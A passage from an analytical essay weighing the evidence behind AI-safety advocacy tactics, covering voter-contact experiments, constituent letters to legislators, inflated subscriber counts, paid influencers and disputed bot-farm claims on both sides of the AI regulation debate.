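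A personal message seems to do much more. Before the 2018 midterm elections, an app called Outvote helped people text their friends about voting and randomized part of the process. Aaron Schein and colleagues estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 15.3. In an earlier experiment in Denver and Minneapolis, David Nickerson had canvassers visit households with two voters and urge whoever opened the door to vote. About 60% of the effect on that person passed to the other voter.

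These effects are larger than most campaigns achieve, but the friends were asking for something simple. Nearly everyone already thinks voting is good, and it happens on a known day. A friend who texts "remember to vote" doesn't have to change anyone's mind. So the results are better evidence for asking worried friends to take a specific step, one of 80,000 Hours's suggestions, than for trying to convert unworried ones. For AI, the equivalent experiment would be to randomly choose which of a volunteer's worried friends she asks to call their representative, and then count the calls.

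### What a representative's office hears

80,000 Hours claims that over 90% of congressional staff in surveys say a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. This matches a 2015 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices. About 94% of staff said visits would have some or a lot of influence, and 92% said the same of personalised emails.

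Much of those totals comes from respondents who answered "some". In the Foundation's 2010 survey, 46% said a constituent's visit would have "a lot" of influence and 51% said "some". For personalised emails, the figures were 19% and 69%. About half said form emails would have at least some influence. But 82% said a lobbyist's visit would too, so the survey is weak evidence that constituents would prevail over a lobbyist who asked for the opposite.

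Staff were also describing a hypothetical member who hadn't firmly decided, and the survey can't show how many members are in that position on a given bill. Few people who work for a politician would tell a researcher that letters from voters make no difference. To measure the influence of contact, a researcher has to compare how legislators vote.

In Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole's experiment in Michigan, a lobbying group arranged for constituents to call randomly chosen state legislators in support of a bill against school bullying. The calls raised the chance of a vote in favour by about 12 percentage points. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a random half of state representatives the results of a survey of their own constituents about a spending proposal. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The New Mexico experiment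 is the closest to the Team Human plan, because it changed only what politicians thought voters believed.

Both experiments suggest that contact can matter in a state legislature, where members may hear little from voters. A member of Congress deciding whether to restrict AI would hear from many more people, including a well-funded industry, and would also have to consider party leaders.

Campaigns tend to claim victories without such comparisons. PauseAI, which wants a global halt to developing the most advanced AI, recalls that its volunteers and others contacted senators about a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that the Senate then removed it by 99 votes to 1. State officials of both parties had also opposed the moratorium, and such a wide margin suggests it would have failed without PauseAI. Politicians can also change their minds without hearing from voters. In *The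 AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi attributes Representative Greg Casar's concern to reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

80,000 Hours says that offices may treat one personal letter as a sign that many other constituents feel the same. That inference becomes less reliable when a campaign asks people to write. Suppose one worried constituent in 100 would normally write a letter, so ten letters suggest about 1,000 worried constituents. If a campaign persuades one in ten to write, ten letters suggest only about 100. An office unaware of the campaign would overestimate the number of worried constituents tenfold, even though every letter was sincere. Offices that know about the campaign will give each letter less weight.

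Form letters also count for less because copying an email takes a few seconds, which shows little about how much the sender cares. PauseAI's *Take action* offers an "Email Builder" to people who want to write to politicians, and 80,000 Hours advises them to write the message themselves rather than have an AI do it. As AI tools make it easier to produce emails that look personal, a visit should become relatively more convincing.

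### Ten conversations each, or one video

Advocates with limited time may wonder whether conversations or videos reach more people. The numbers below are hypothetical, except for the 1.6 million views that The Philadelphia Inquirer reported for one of ControlAI's paid collaborations.

Suppose 500 people each talk to 10 acquaintances. If 3% of those 5,000 acquaintances change their minds, that is 150 people. The video changes about as many minds, 160, if it persuades 0.01% of its viewers. The video reaches 320 times as many people, so a conversation has to be 320 times as likely as a viewing to change someone's mind for the totals to be equal. The table shows how the comparison changes with the two rates.

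| Share persuaded by a conversation | Share persuaded by the video | Minds changed by conversations | Minds changed by the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01% | 150 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 50 | 160 |
| 3% | 0.001% | 150 | 16 |
| 3% | 0.1% | 150 | 1,600 |

Nobody has measured either rate for AI risk. The 3% is similar to what Kalla and Broockman's results imply, but their canvassers were trained and the subject was immigration. The video's rate may be impossible to measure with an ordinary survey. If about half of people already hold an opinion, detecting a difference of 0.01 percentage points between two randomly chosen groups takes about 390 million people in each, which is more than the population of the United States. Pollsters could therefore fail to notice whether a video easily beat the conversations or did almost nothing.

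Counts of views and conversations can also overstate how many people were reached. Volunteers in the same town will share many acquaintances, so if 500 of them have 5,000 conversations but reach only 2,500 different people, 3% of those people is 75. But the overlap could help if AI risk spreads as a complex contagion, because people who hear about it from two friends may be more than twice as likely to change their minds as people who hear from one.

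Some people will also move the other way. If 3% become worried and 2% decide that the volunteers are cranks, the net gain is 50 people, not 150. How long the changes last matters too. If half of the 150 changes last a year but only a tenth of the video's 160 do, 75 changes from the conversations will remain, compared with 16 from the video.

Conversations can sustain a cascade only if each person persuades at least one other on average. In the example, each volunteer persuades an average of 0.3 people. If everyone who is persuaded also talks to 10 new people with the same success, the original 150 persuade 45 more, who persuade about 14, and so on, until the total levels off at 150 / (1 − 0.3), or about 214. With 10 conversations each, a self-sustaining cascade would take a persuasion rate of at least 10%, more than three times the rate in the example, and every new convert would have to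 be willing to speak up.

### When the crowd looks bigger than it is

Team Human advertises creators with more than 300 million subscribers. As Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out, this is a count of subscriptions, not of unique people, signatures or followers who agree. Rober alone has 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the total. The number of separate subscribers could be anywhere from 83 million, if everyone who follows any of the channels also follows Rober, to about 300 million, if nobody follows more than one. That number includes people outside the United States, abandoned accounts and many children, who can't vote.

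Five days after the launch, a press release from the Center for AI Safety gave the number of subscriptions but not the number of people who had signed, which would be much better evidence of support. A reader who remembers "300 million" may well mistake it for the size of the movement.

The Team Human website also combines groups that want different things. It cites both the statement on superintelligence and the AI employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatories by 6 October. Diario TI notes that the statement calls for a prohibition, while the employees want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI if necessary. An employee could therefore sign the letter and still oppose the prohibition.

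Payment can also make a few opinions look like many. Team Human says its creators received nothing for signing, although the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators have to label as sponsored. On the industry's side, marketing agencies working on behalf of Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat of Chinese AI. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts that this came out because they also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers such campaigns.

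The influencers whom Model Republic traced to the marketing firm Urban Legend often promoted articles that also seem to have been paid for. Four of the five articles from the site Trending Politics were in a "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" category. Another site published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

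Reports about paid influence can exaggerate it too. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* says at the start that AI industry groups paid all of the influencers, but later acknowledges no conclusive link to Nvidia. It also gives the influencers who supported the chip sales a combined following of 14 million, a figure open to the same objection as Team Human's 300 million.

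### Fake accounts on both sides

80,000 Hours makes the more serious accusation that someone is funding bot farms, networks of automated accounts, to fill X with posts against AI regulation and make this view look more popular than it is. As evidence, the writer reports seeing such accounts every day, but admits not knowing for sure who is behind them.

People are poor judges of whether an account is a bot. In 2021 Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues reported that people were more likely to think a Twitter profile was a bot if they disagreed with it. Somebody who argues for AI regulation every day will meet many hostile strangers, and some who seem automated will be real people.

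The closest support comes from Obsolete, which reports that bots posing as young women boosted posts by groups tied to the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project documented the bots. We can't tell from the bots who was paying for them, because spam accounts often interact with other people's posts to look more human. Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to an account called "John Doomer", which posed as an extreme opponent of AI and posted violent images. If the link is right, the account misrepresented what critics of AI are like, which could make ordinary people more reluctant to side with them.

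So there is evidence that some fake accounts promoted the industry's side, but not of the enormous operation that 80,000 Hours describes. Much of that evidence comes from Johnston or from the Midas Project's own publication, Model Republic, so the reports aren't independent of each other. Model Republic's investigation is also about real influencers who were probably paid, which is a different kind of deception.

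The best-documented bot farm was on the other side, opposing American data centres. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted against the data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that the sample posts used the same illustrations as posts OpenAI had described in June. OpenAI had reported that accounts probably based in China used ChatGPT to make them. The operation also shared legitimate news about electricity prices.

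Darren Linvill of Clemson University then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that no real people had seen the posts about data centres. He didn't trace all 200 accounts, but those he found can't have caused the backlash.

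X's announcement, by contrast, had 3.2 million views when Stan reported on it. Far more people therefore heard that fake accounts opposed data centres than saw what those accounts had posted. Some may have concluded that the opposition itself was fake, although polls and ballots show that it was real. Accusations of fakery, including the claim about pro-industry bots, can distort second-order beliefs as much as fake accounts do. Anyone who wants to prove the claim about bots should, like Linvill, identify the accounts, preserve their posts and count how many people saw them.

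Opponents of a slowdown also accuse the other side of manufacturing support. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* points out that two non-profits helped to organize the employees' letter, and traces links between them and effective altruism. Some links are financial, but others are as slight as an account on the movement's forum and a talk at one of its conferences. None of them suggests that the signatures were false. Most petitions have organizers, and having them doesn't make the employees who sign insincere.

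### Is it fair to use social proof?

Even accurate social proof makes some people uncomfortable. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on how many people fear it. Someone who believes in the danger because her friends do may be unable to explain her belief, and may drop it when it becomes unpopular. Campaigners could use the same method to spread a falsehood, so its success is no evidence that they are right. The problem is worse between friends, because a friend expects an honest conversation and may feel used if the other person came with talking points and no intention of changing his own mind.

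The usual reply is that silence also misleads. A worried person who keeps quiet at dinner lets everyone else assume she is calm, which can add to pluralistic ignorance. She influences the others whether or not she speaks, so she may as well do it truthfully. The same applies to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated but keeps quiet among worried friends, as some members of effective altruist groups may do.

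This is a good argument for saying what one thinks, but a weaker one for repeating it. 80,000 Hours wants people to express their views repeatedly on every platform so that journalists and officials see what the public believes. But someone scanning X can't easily tell 50 posts by one person from single posts by 50 people. If the most worried people post every day and everybody else stays quiet, what officials see will be as unrepresentative as before, but in the other direction. A good poll would give them a more accurate picture, though it wouldn't show them who is prepared to act.

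When most Americans tell Quinnipiac that AI companies should meet independent safety standards, a senator in a democracy has a reason to listen, whether or not their fears are justified. But their agreement is very little evidence about whether AI could escape human control, because most of them have no special knowledge and heard about the danger from the same sources. Citing the poll to a senator is therefore easier to defend than using it to convince an undecided friend, who needs to hear the reasons.

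One way to check a use of social proof is to ask whether it would still work if the audience knew how the organizers had obtained it. An undisclosed paid post would lose most of its effect, while a count of verified signatures would still be nearly as persuasive. So would a neighbour who says she is worried, explains why, and admits that she got the idea from a video.
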